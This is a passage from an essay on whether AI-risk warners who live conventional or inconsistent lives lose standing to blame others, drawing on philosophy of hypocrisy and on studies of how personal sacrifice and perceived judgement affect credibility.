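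The philosopher Macalester Bell denies that hypocrites lose the right to blame others. People can also be petty, mean or arrogant when they blame, and nobody thinks they lose that right. Fritz and Miller answer that hypocrisy is special because only the hypocrite rejects the moral equality that gives people the right. Jeffers and Schaefer, in *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* (2025), doubt that explanation. Hypocrites who get caught usually apologize for breaking the rule, not for criticizing others who broke it, and societies that don't value equality condemn hypocrites too. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends the equality view against other objections, so the dispute is still open.

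By Fritz and Miller's standard, Bengio, who reportedly regrets his life's work, can criticize people who are still building AI. Musk is in a weaker position to criticize OpenAI for racing, but that doesn't affect whether OpenAI is racing. Predicting extinction also doesn't require blaming anyone, so a person with no standing to criticize his rivals can still be right that there is a 10% chance they will kill everyone.

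It also isn't obvious that people without standing should keep quiet. In *The Good and the Wrong of Hypocritical Blaming*, Upadhyaya (2023) observes that even hypocritical blame seems better than silence. This is especially plausible when lives are at stake. If a founder's criticism would make a reckless competitor more careful, it would be strange for him to withhold it because his own record was poor.

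Jeffers and Schaefer think the point of condemning hypocrites is to deter people from faking commitments. In their main example, a vegan organization wants to hire a committed vegan for a comfortable job, and a meat-eater can easily claim to be one. If being exposed as a hypocrite is unpleasant enough, the meat-eater won't try, and the employer can believe what applicants say. AI safety organizations face the same problem when they hire, so asking doomers how they live is useful.

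Accusations of hypocrisy discourage pretending only if sincere people rarely face them. Jeffers and Schaefer warn against opportunistic accusations, such as those against Al Gore from commentators who normally see nothing wrong with private jets. If critics called every doomer with a pension a hypocrite, sincere doomers would suffer as much as pretenders, so the charge would no longer discourage pretending in particular.

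### The cost of looking odd

A doomer who tries to satisfy the critics risks losing credibility in another way. If he tells a government minister that he has emptied his pension and moved into a shelter to protest full-time, he will seem sincere, but the minister may wonder about his judgement. Doomers already have trouble being taken seriously. Wennerberg writes that he went to a talk on a book critical of the technology industry and asked why activists who fear extinction and opponents of data centres seem so disconnected, and the audience laughed.

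To rely on a warning, a listener has to think the warner is both sincere and sensible. In the invented example, the listener was 73% sure of the warner's sincerity when his life was unchanged, and would be 94% sure if he had changed it. Suppose the listener is also 90% sure that a warner who lives conventionally has good judgement, but only 60% sure about one who has drastically changed his life. Then the chance that the warner is both sincere and sensible is 65% for the first and 56% for the second. Changing his life would help only if the listener stayed at least 70% sure of his judgement.

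Warners can partly avoid this problem by making sacrifices that are costly but easy to understand. A person doesn't look unhinged for leaving a job and giving up shares on principle, as Coxon did, or for giving a large part of their salary to safety research.

Smaller, ordinary changes might be enough to win back trust. In another experiment by Attari and her colleagues, 1,772 people read about a climate researcher who either still had a large carbon footprint or had reduced it. One who used to fly all over the world but now took only two trips a year to give talks was about as credible as researchers in the earlier surveys who had a small footprint. So was one who had only changed his light bulbs and turned down his heating. The participants judged the researcher by what he did now.
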